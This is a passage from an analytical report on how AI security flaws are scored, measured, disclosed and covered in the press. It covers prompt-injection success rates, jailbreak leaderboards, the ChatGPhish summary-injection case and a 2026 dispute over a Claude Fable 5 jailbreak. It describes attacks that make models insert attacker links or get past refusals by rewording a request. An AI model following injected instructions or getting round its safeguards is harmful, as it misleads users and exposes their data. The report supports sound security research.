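The most developed alternative is OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and it was still the current version in the middle of the year. According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS combines a CVSS 4.0 base score with a score for the risks of AI agents, a threat multiplier and a factor for any protections in place. The agent score covers, for example, how independently the agent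 acts and which tools it can use.

*OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* explains that CVSS treats a flaw as a fixed property of code. AIVSS instead makes severity depend on how an organisation has set up its agent, which corrects the most serious mismatch between CVSS and AI agents. The same prompt injection should therefore score lower in Willison's translation app than in his email assistant. OWASP suggests using the scores to decide whether to keep an agent, limit its features or stop using it.

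AIVSS still relies on the assessor's judgement, for example about how autonomous an agent is. It also inherits any doubts about the base score. Spektion describes that base as the score of a published CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, but a general weakness such as prompt injection has no single entry. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which assessed a system for clinical recommendations, worked around this by borrowing the scores of known flaws in other products, so the scores were not specific to the clinical system.

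Other proposals start from the same complaint. *CORTEX* (2025), which sorts AI systems into risk tiers, argues that CVSS cannot include AI-specific factors and does not account for the stages of an AI system's life.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

An attack success rate depends on the testers' choices, although it seems firmer than an assessor's scores because it comes from a test. The testers decide what counts as an attempt, what counts as a success, and which version of the system to attack.

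In the largest public test of indirect prompt injection, the success rate depended heavily on which attempts were counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 contestants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, such as an assistant checking a user's inbox for urgent messages. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those submitted. The paper uses the lower figure, which makes sense because contestants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit. Its rates for individual models run from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

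In most scenarios, they also counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then sent the user a reply that gave no sign of it. Counting every harmful action would probably have produced higher rates. But contestants could read the agent's conversation with the user and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and warn that the results do not show how often real attacks happen.

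The number of tries matters just as much. VentureBeat collected these figures from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026:

| Where the agent worked | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restricted coding environment | 200 | None needed | 0% |
| A graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| A graphical interface | Up to 200 | Off | 78.6% |
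| A graphical interface | Up to 200 | On | 57.1% |

Someone could truthfully describe this model as immune to prompt injection or as beaten most of the time, depending on which result they cited. The success rate for a single try also does not predict the rate after many tries. If each try had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker's cumulative success rate would pass 78.6% by the eighth try. The measured rate was no higher than that after 200 tries, so some situations must have been far harder to attack than others. For a company, the rate after many tries is more useful when an attacker can keep sending emails, and the single-try rate is more useful when the agent will meet a hostile page only once.

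Safeguards around a model can make more difference than the model itself. In tests of its browser agent, Anthropic found that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's earlier safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 13.8% to 1.9%. The automated, adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, but Anthropic calculated the rate as a share of all attacks, so the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 tries could be much higher than 1.4%. Including the 0.5% from the competition, Opus 4.5 has four published rates, all of which are correct.

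Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that this resistance was among the largest safety gains of Claude Opus 5 over Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a separate Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

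This is real progress, but the figures don't justify calling the problem "solved". Even if the test scenarios were typical of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Real attackers would also study the defence and adapt to it. A company with millions of users has to consider how many attacks they will face, since even a very low success rate can produce many victims.

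### Counting universal jailbreaks

Testers of jailbreaks also have to decide whether the model's answer is useful to an attacker. A model may stop refusing but give vague or wrong advice, so a tester who counts every answer that isn't a refusal will report a higher success rate than one who counts only answers an attacker could act on.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) try to avoid both problems. Their minimum standard for safeguards concerns "operational compliance", meaning practical help with a harmful task. They also look for universal jailbreaks instead of quoting one average rate. A universal jailbreak, by their definition, succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. In July 2026 they tested each model with 1,000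 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random | Universal among 500 from experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The cost is easier for a layperson to interpret than a percentage, although it assumes that the attacker already has a toolkit like the researchers'. Timm and colleagues argue that the gap between companies matters because a criminal refused by one model can switch to another. For the two models that resisted every attack, they calculated the least an attacker would probably have to spend. That minimum for the most secure model is more than a hundred times the cost of breaking the cheapest one.

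A jailbreak counts as "universal" here even if it works only on requests about hacking, but one that succeeds 74% of the time in all five domains does not count. A single total can also hide changes in individual domains. Experts had found ten jailbreaks that were universal for biology in Grok 4.3 and found none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains.

Timm and colleagues write that passing the test does not guarantee security. They left out attacks that adapt to a particular model, although they describe these as powerful. Claude Fable 5, the model in the June 2026 dispute over a jailbreak, had a clean result in July, but this shows only that it withstood a fixed set of common techniques.

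### The top risk with few incidents

Specialists regard prompt injection as more important than recorded incidents would suggest. On 4 August 2026 OWASP published its third list of the top ten risks of LLM applications, and practitioners put prompt injection first, as they had in both earlier lists. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that it would not make the top ten if OWASP ranked risks by recorded incidents alone.

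OWASP explains this by saying that companies work hard to defend against injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database and the count "understates the risk". That is plausible but difficult to test, because the count would be low whether the danger was well defended against or exaggerated. It could also be low because victims fail to notice injections, or because criminals don't bother with them while ordinary phishing still works. A list based on practitioners' views also reflects which risks they have heard most about.

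OWASP notes that misinformation is among the top risks by number of incidents, yet practitioners ranked it seventh, up from ninth. Practitioners' views and the incident record agree closely on the second-ranked risk, the disclosure of sensitive information. The ranking is best understood as a guide to what developers should design for. OWASP's main advice is to assume that a prompt injection will eventually work and to limit what the model can then do.

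Researchers have also searched the web for injections instead of waiting for victims to report them. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, across 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the sample. They also searched two other sources specifically for injections, which brought the total to about 15,400.

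Khodayari and colleagues call injection on web pages widespread, but they found it on about eight pages in every million. Site operators had placed 81% of the injections in the archive themselves, so most were not aimed at users. Many of these operators wanted to protect their content from AI systems or to detect automated visitors. The most common instruction told the AI to return random numbers. About 1,500 of the roughly 15,400 injections were meant to improve somebody's reputation, a purpose closer to that of the hidden text in CVs.

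They then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections, in 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of cases, a rate reached by smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

These figures probably understate the danger. A search for known phrases misses any attack that uses new wording, including a plausible lie with no command in it. The study also searched only archived public pages, and an attacker who wants a particular company's data would more likely send an email or a document. The study is therefore good evidence that an ordinary page is very unlikely to carry a crude injection, but weak evidence about targeted attacks.

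### Which reports companies accept

Much of what the public learns about flaws in AI products depends on whether companies listen to the people who find them. Many companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which says what researchers may test and how to report a flaw. Some also run a bug bounty, which pays for valid reports.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting a flaw and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI in their policies. Policies that took a position usually accepted reports of conventional security failures, such as unauthorised access to data (91%), and often accepted reports of prompt injection (71%). They rarely accepted reports of jailbreaks (27%) or hallucinations (17%), which are answers that a model invents. The acceptance rates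 cannot refer to all 264 companies, since most policies never mention AI.

Piao and colleagues classify 46 of the companies as proactive, because they say which AI reports they want, 115 as silent, and 103 as restrictive. The restrictive group includes companies with no reporting channel as well as those that refuse AI reports. If all 96 companies without a channel are in this group, only seven had a channel and refused AI reports, which would make neglect a much more common problem than refusal.

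A company may leave jailbreaks out of its bug bounty even if it considers them harmful, because a bounty works best for flaws that engineers can reproduce and repair, and a model cannot be patched like a line of code. But the exclusion may lead researchers to think that jailbreaks matter less, and it leaves a gap in the record. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these companies and found that the policies concentrated on technical flaws, while most incidents concerned harmful content. Their incident data end in December 2024, and companies may have updated their policies since.

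### OpenAI and the Permiso report

Even a company that invites reports about prompt injection may disagree with a researcher about a particular one. In spring 2026 the security company Permiso found that a web page could influence ChatGPT's summary of it. ChatGPT would summarise the page and then add a false security warning, a link or a QR code chosen by the attacker, with nothing to show that it came from the page. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* gives this timeline:

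- 29 April: Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles bug reports for companies.
- 30 April: OpenAI replied that the report lacked the detail needed to reproduce the problem, and marked it "Not Reproducible".
- 1 May: Permiso sent a revised report with more steps and screenshots. It was first classed as "Not Applicable", then as a duplicate of an earlier report.
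- 7 May: Permiso asked to discuss the wider impact.
- 29 May: Permiso published its findings.

Origo's *Riasztást adtak ki, súlyosan sebezhető a ChatGPT* (2026), a Hungarian summary of The Register's original story, reports that the researchers denied that the second report was a duplicate and tried to contest the decision, but nobody replied. OpenAI did not answer The Register's questions either. Origo comments that the company seemed to want to hush the matter up.

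The timeline supports a milder reading at least as well. Marking a report "duplicate" means that somebody else had already reported the same problem, which is closer to admitting the problem exists than to denying it. Companies rarely show a researcher the earlier report, so the researcher usually cannot check. OpenAI may have been working on a fix, or may have judged the risk too small to hurry, and its silence makes it impossible to tell which. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* inferred from the timeline that OpenAI had not yet fixed the problem. All the details of the exchange come from Permiso, which sells security products and gains from the publicity.

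OpenAI had closed the report as "Not Reproducible", but Tech Jacks Solutions' *ChatGPhish* (2026), an automatically generated briefing for security teams, gave the flaw a CVSS score of 7.5, or High. Readers who saw only the score would think the flaw serious, while those who saw only OpenAI's label might doubt that it existed. The practical danger is somewhere in between, since the victim has to ask for a summary of a doctored page and then follow the link or scan the code. According to Origo, the researchers could only advise users to be wary of unexpected warnings and links in ChatGPT's answers.

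OpenAI has accepted other reports of the same general kind. The security company Radware reported a flaw through Bugcrowd in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August (The Record). Another company, Check Point, found a flaw that could have leaked users' conversations. OpenAI fixed it on 20 February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it (The Hacker News, 2026). Both flaws could expose private data, which fits the pattern in the policies that Piao and colleagues studied.

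Programmes also sometimes reverse a first refusal. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) says he reported that ChatGPT had exposed other people's personal information, and that OpenAI's programme later reopened his reports, gave them the highest priority and paid him $2,000. He notes a difficulty specific to LLMs. Because a chatbot can invent convincing personal details, staff may at first be unable to tell a data breach from a hallucination.

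Companies can also respond differently to the same finding. 文少 (2026), in *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险*, reports that the security company LayerX found a weakness in six AI browser products that could expose saved passwords. LayerX notified the makers between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI fixed its browser, and Perplexity closed the report without acting. Anthropic attempted a fix, but LayerX tested it and found it did not solve the problem.

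## How news and social media describe AI security flaws

Few people outside the security industry read severity scores or disclosure reports, so they are more likely to hear of a jailbreak or a prompt injection in a news article, a video or a Reddit post. Researchers have measured how often such coverage mentions the dangers of AI, but nobody seems to have published a content analysis of how it treats jailbreaks or prompt injection. The closest study is a word count in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023), which found that people wrote "jailbreak" more often than "prompt injection" in two Reddit forums about ChatGPT and OpenAI up to March 2023.

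Studies of general AI coverage still give a rough idea of how much of it concerns security. One can also compare what a security agency and an AI company wrote about prompt injection with how journalists interpreted it.

### Warnings about AI and reports of flaws

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. Software then labelled the 49,120 sentences about AI with semantic frames, the kinds of situation that their words described. For example, "warning" signals a frame in which somebody warns about something.

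The sites went from publishing an average of 132 articles about AI a month to 842, slightly more than a sixfold rise, although the paper's abstract says media attention rose tenfold. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame grew from 37.7% to 44.8%. These figures imply that the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380, mostly because the sites were publishing much more about AI.

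Warning frames became three times as common relative to other frames but were still rare, at 845 of the 371,183 frames in the later period, or about one in 440. AI figured in almost 82% of them, but a high share is to be expected because Ryazanov and colleagues analysed only sentences that mentioned AI. The 82% also includes cases where "AI" was part of the description of whoever gave the warning, such as an AI expert.

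Two annotators read 400 danger-related sentences, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger. One found that it was in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Much of the growth came from stories about people using AI for fraud, abuse or cheating in exams, and from references to unspecified AI risks.

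Most of these dangers do not depend on a security flaw. The attack frame, which is closer to security, was no more common after ChatGPT's release than before. But that frame covers all kinds of attacks, including military ones, and the articles studied date from no later than May 2023, before AI agents were widely used.

Ryazanov and colleagues describe the later coverage as more cautious "and even alarmist". Warnings became more common in their data, but showing that the warnings were exaggerated would require comparing them with the actual risks. Journalists may have had more warnings to report. The later articles also quoted people and mentioned business and political leaders more often.

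Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, give a better idea of how much attention security flaws receive. They gathered 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by 168 news outlets in 27 countries. GPT-4o extracted 47,731 descriptions of negative effects from 16,312 of the articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these descriptions by hand, and these are some of the categories:

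| Kind of harm | Number out of 1,060 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | 140 | 13.2% |
| Deception and manipulation | 100 | 9.4% |
| Privacy | 72 | 6.8% |
| Threats to humanity's existence | 38 | 3.6% |
| Security | 29 | 2.7% |
| Environmental | 18 | 1.7% |

The security category covers people exploiting vulnerabilities in AI, so it should include prompt injection. It probably misses some stories about jailbreaks, because each description received only one label. For example, if a chatbot explained how to make a chemical weapon, the researchers would probably have classed the harm as dangerous content. The 2.7% is a rough figure for security flaws of all kinds, and the share for jailbreaks and prompt injection alone could be higher or lower.

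Security is missing from the study's main results because GPT-4o, which sorted the remaining descriptions, was too unreliable at recognising it. Allaham and colleagues reported only the six broad categories in which GPT-4o had found at least 70% of the cases they had identified by hand. It had found 49% for system and operational risks, the category that contains security. In the published ranking, societal risks such as job losses and political deception come first, appearing in 50.6% of the articles that described harms, followed by legal and rights-related risks at 32.9%. The absence of security from this ranking is not evidence that the press ignored it.

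*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) used a different list of risks and also found that news coverage emphasised socioeconomic and environmental harms. American outlets' political orientation was related to which risks they covered. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) found that coverage was generally optimistic but more reserved in articles about regulation and security. Neither study isolates flaws in the AI systems themselves.

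### What social media leave out

*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how five channels discussed LLMs in health between December 2022 and December 2024. It covered 2,254 American news articles, 634 press releases about research, 3,559 YouTube videos, 3,272 TikTok videos and 12,054 Reddit posts. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, labelled the risks each item mentioned.

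TikTok videos and Reddit posts mentioned risks less often than news articles and research press releases did. The most common concern everywhere was poor-quality information, such as invented facts or biased answers, which came up in 79% of news articles, 76% of YouTube videos and 57% of press releases. The least common was harm to the human side of healthcare, mentioned in 3.3% of TikTok videos and 6.2% of Reddit posts. TikTok and YouTube videos had the most positive tone.

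Some of this gap could be due to length, since longer items have more room to mention a risk. The median TikTok video contained 228 words and the median Reddit post 297, compared with 898 for a news article and 3,228 for a YouTube video. Zhou and colleagues left out the replies to Reddit posts, where other users may have raised objections. These figures are therefore not evidence that people on TikTok and Reddit know less about the risks.

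The study covers little about security directly. It groups security with oversight and regulation in a broad category called risks to "technology accountability". The common examples in this category were biased algorithms, unauthorised imitation of people or their work, and harmful misuse. The study cannot show how often people mentioned risks such as a prompt injection causing an assistant to leak medical records it can access.

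Zhou and colleagues' most relevant finding for security is that few items outside YouTube explained that LLMs generate text from probabilities and do not look up answers. About 31% of YouTube videos explained this, but fewer than 3% of items did in each of the other four channels, including 0.2% on TikTok. David C's explanation of why prompt injection has no complete fix starts from the fact that LLMs generate text this way, so most of this material would not help somebody follow his argument. Articles about security may explain it more often than articles about health do. At least three reports on his post, in TechRadar, Computer Weekly and The Record, explained that an LLM predicts the next token.

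### The NCSC's post and its press notice

In a December 2025 post for the NCSC's cyber security readers, David C qualified his two most alarming claims. He saw a "good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection "in the same way" as SQL injection. He also wrote that a "similar wave of breaches may follow" if companies build AI into their applications without designing for the problem. He advised teams to limit what a system can do and to log its activity, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones could give early warning.

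Some of the coverage dropped the first qualification, "in the same way". The headline of TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* ends the quotation before those words, although the article gives the whole sentence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*, which mentions the NCSC's warning in passing, cuts the quotation at the same point and never gives the missing words.

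Without those words, a reader could think that nothing helps against prompt injection. David C meant that developers can reduce the risk but have no equivalent of the parameterised query. The distortion is small, because he also wrote that he would argue the risk "can't be mitigated", and Gizmodo later quoted his advice on reducing the risk and impact.

The second claim became much stronger as it spread, and the change seems to have started at the NCSC. ADS, a British trade association for the defence and security industries, and Security on Screen published identical text about the post, titled *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) and *Mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches, NCSC warns*. CIR Magazine's *Firms warned over AI vulnerability misunderstanding* repeats it almost word for word. The text is almost certainly the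 NCSC's own press notice. It warns of data breaches "exceeding" those that SQL injection caused in the 2010s, which could affect British businesses and citizens into the next decade. David C's post had predicted only a similar wave.

Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* went further, saying that the breaches would "probably" exceed the earlier ones. It also quoted a sentence from the press notice and attributed it to the NCSC's research team, which suggests that the notice was one of its sources. *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches* (Mitchell, 2025) reported the warning on the day the post was published and described the possible breaches as "huge" in its headline.

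Other headlines added emotion without changing the facts much. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* calls the warning urgent, a word David C did not use. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* is similarly emotional, but the article makes clear that he was addressing security professionals. Computer Weekly was less clear about this, writing that many "users" were confusing the two attacks.

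Computer Weekly also gave the fullest account of the NCSC's advice, including all four steps that David C recommends. Its weakest passage is a claim that most objective authorities think the only way to avoid prompt injection is to stop using LLMs. It names none of these authorities, and David C advised against LLMs only where a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* improves on the NCSC post it covers. It quotes both of David C's qualified sentences in full and follows up on his rule for limiting an LLM's privileges, which he calls "attractively simple". The Record reports that the person who proposed the rule on social media had acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". The NCSC's post leaves out this drawback, which a company weighing the advice needs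 to know.

The Record also describes real attacks of varying seriousness. Some attackers stole secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant. Others got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, which may embarrass the company but does not directly harm users. The article describes manipulating CV screening as possible "at least in theory", although applicants were already trying it.

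### OpenAI's post on Atlas

OpenAI addressed its post of 22 December 2025 partly to users of its Atlas browser. Most of the post is about a security update and the automated attacker that led to it. Near the end, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and immediately added that it was optimistic about continuing to reduce the real-world risk. The post ends with three of the safety tips on OpenAI's guidance page.

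Many journalists led with OpenAI's concession that no update would make an agent completely safe, rather than with the update itself. This was reasonable, since people need to know that when deciding whether to let an agent into their email. It also did not misrepresent the post, in which OpenAI called prompt injection a "long-term AI security challenge" near the beginning and expected to work on it for years.

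News outlets varied in how closely they kept to the original wording, that prompt injections are "unlikely to ever" be fully solved. The headline of Fortune's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) weakened this to "may never", while Gizmodo's subheading kept the meaning with "will likely never". A subheading in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* made it a certainty, with the problem described as one that "won't be 'solved'", though the full sentence appears just below it.

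Some headlines also changed how OpenAI's motives appeared. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that monitors AI incidents, titled its entry on the story *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025). "Admits" suggests that the company was forced to disclose the risks, but OpenAI had volunteered the information in a post about its own security work. The Indian Express, whose headline appears in the same entry, wrote that OpenAI "sounds alarm", which makes the company sound like an outside observer of a flaw in its own product.

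The OECD entry classes the problem as a hazard, meaning that harm is plausible, because nobody had reported any specific harm from it in the coverage. The headlines lacked this useful distinction between plausible and actual harm, so someone reading that a flaw may never go away could easily assume it was already causing widespread damage.

Nolan's article contains the most useful criticism of OpenAI. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told her that automated testing can catch obvious failures but does not change the underlying problem. He doubted that the trade-off made sense for everyday users until there were clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI's post plays down these concerns and emphasises how quickly the company finds and fixes attacks.

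The headline on her article overstates one of these comments. It attributes the view that the risks are "a feature not a bug" to "experts", but only Eriksen says this in the article, and he says that one "could even argue" it. The article also describes Atlas's Watch mode as asking users to confirm sensitive actions, which seems to confuse it with the separate confirmation requests. Watch mode responds to the user looking away, so a user who relied on this description would misunderstand what the feature requires of them.

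Gizmodo took a lighter tone, suggesting in its headline that "a little more AI" might fix a bleak situation, but it repeated OpenAI's optimism and all three tips. It also reported that the consulting firm Gartner had told companies to block AI browsers, and that Google was adding a second model to check an agent's plans without seeing any outside content. Readers could therefore compare OpenAI's approach with a more cautious policy and a different technical defence.

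### Whether the coverage exaggerated

| Original wording | Later wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| David C: "never be properly mitigated in the same way" | TechRadar headline: "never be properly mitigated" | Drops the comparison with SQL injection |
| David C: "a similar wave of breaches may follow" | Press notice, as ADS published it: breaches "exceeding those seen" | Larger |
| David C: "a similar wave of breaches may follow" | Computer Weekly: "probably exceeding that" | Larger and more likely |
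| OpenAI: "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" | Nolan's headline: "may never be fully 'solved'" | Less certain |
| OpenAI: "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" | Gizmodo: "will likely never be fully 'solved'" | None |
| OpenAI: "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" | eWeek: "won't be 'solved'" | More certain |

The coverage was mostly accurate about whether prompt injection can be fixed. The NCSC and OpenAI had both said that a complete solution was improbable, and where a headline or subheading overstated this, the article usually gave the full quotation. Some of the coverage exaggerated the likely damage, but journalists were partly repeating the NCSC's publicity, which made stronger claims than the agency's more careful statements.

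The articles also used the same name for different attacks. Nolan wrote about hackers who hide instructions in websites, documents or emails, which is the indirect form. ITPro described a model's inability to tell a developer's prompts from a user's inputs, which makes the user the attacker. Computer Weekly's examples included getting a model to help create malware, which most specialists would call a jailbreak. Someone who read only ITPro's definition would have little reason to think that a stranger's email could make their own assistant act against them.

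These articles are examples and cannot establish how the press as a whole covers AI security. They concern two statements from one month, all are in English, and several come from trade publications whose readers already know something about security. Newspapers, television and social media users might treat the same statements differently.

Coverage also does not show what readers believed. Allaham and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both draw on agenda-setting theory, which holds that the media influence which issues people consider important, but neither study measured this effect on an audience. Someone who saw only TechRadar's headline may have been more worried than someone who read the whole article, or may have scrolled past without learning what prompt injection is.

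## The June 2026 dispute over the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak

The NCSC and OpenAI were describing a general weakness, and nobody had to act on their statements immediately. In June 2026, an argument about a single jailbreak led the US government to restrict two of Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic responded by turning both off for all its customers for more than two weeks. The people involved meant different things by "jailbreak" and published little of the evidence for their claims.

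### The launch on 9 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected organisations. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the first 12 partners, all American technology or financial firms, were to find and fix flaws in their own software before hackers discovered them. Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and soon added about 40 companies.

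On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, and the public received Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers oversensitive, so they also stopped some harmless requests.

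At the launch, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. It also disclosed that the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

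Readers could easily mistake "no universal jailbreak" for "no jailbreak", but a method that reliably produced one kind of forbidden answer would not have contradicted Anthropic's statement.

### Pliny's claim

Shortly after the launch, a tester known as Pliny the Liberator posted on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Pliny published several screenshots and what they said was the model's system prompt.

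Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny had not jailbroken its safety systems. It said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack or developing a bioweapon. According to the company, Pliny had got the model to keep responding after a refusal, which is possible with nearly all LLMs, but the classifiers work separately from the model. Anthropic also concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

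Pliny counted any answer the model had tried to withhold as a jailbreak, while Anthropic counted only dangerous answers that got past its strongest protection. Persuading a model to drop its refusal is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense of the word, even if the answer is harmless, because the training that makes a model refuse is also a safeguard. But "liberated" suggests that none of the safeguards still worked, which the screenshots did not show.

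### The Amazon report and the order of 12 June

The claim that reached the White House came from researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Fable 5 had refused their request about insecure code, then helped when they reworded it. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding before its chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it with officials on Thursday 11 June.

Accounts of that conversation differ. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy raised the finding during a call about something else, and that officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a person familiar with Amazon's discussions as saying that Amazon was responding to a request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five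 other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

On Friday the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw the models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and mentioned a "national security threat" without giving details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in a series of calls that the bypass was specific and less dangerous than a jailbreak that would remove all the guardrails. Officials disagreed. One told Cai and Haslett that officials had passed Amazon's findings to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and felt they had "proof".

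At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

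| | Pliny's claim | The Amazon report |
|---|---|---|
| How it became known | A public post on X | A private report, which Amazon discussed with Anthropic and US officials |
| What the method reportedly produced | Information on several sensitive subjects | A list of software flaws and, in one case, code showing how to exploit a flaw |
| Evidence the finder published | Screenshots and an alleged system prompt | None |
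| Anthropic's main objection | Some answers came from elsewhere, and the rest were public knowledge | Less capable models could do the same |
| Government response | None reported | Export controls on both models |

### How serious each side considered the bypass

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, describes a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. The government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, the same standard would stop nearly all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks.

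Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had left this out. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the output gave an attacker little new help, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and did not publish the code or the results in detail.

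The June 30 post also divides jailbreaks into three categories. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers block only as a precaution, or sometimes an answer that could help either attackers or defenders. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces one specific kind of dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak produces a wide range. Anthropic put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in the minor category. It had told SecurityWeek that a result that gave no meaningful help with a dangerous activity was not a true jailbreak, but under these categories such a result can count as a minor jailbreak.

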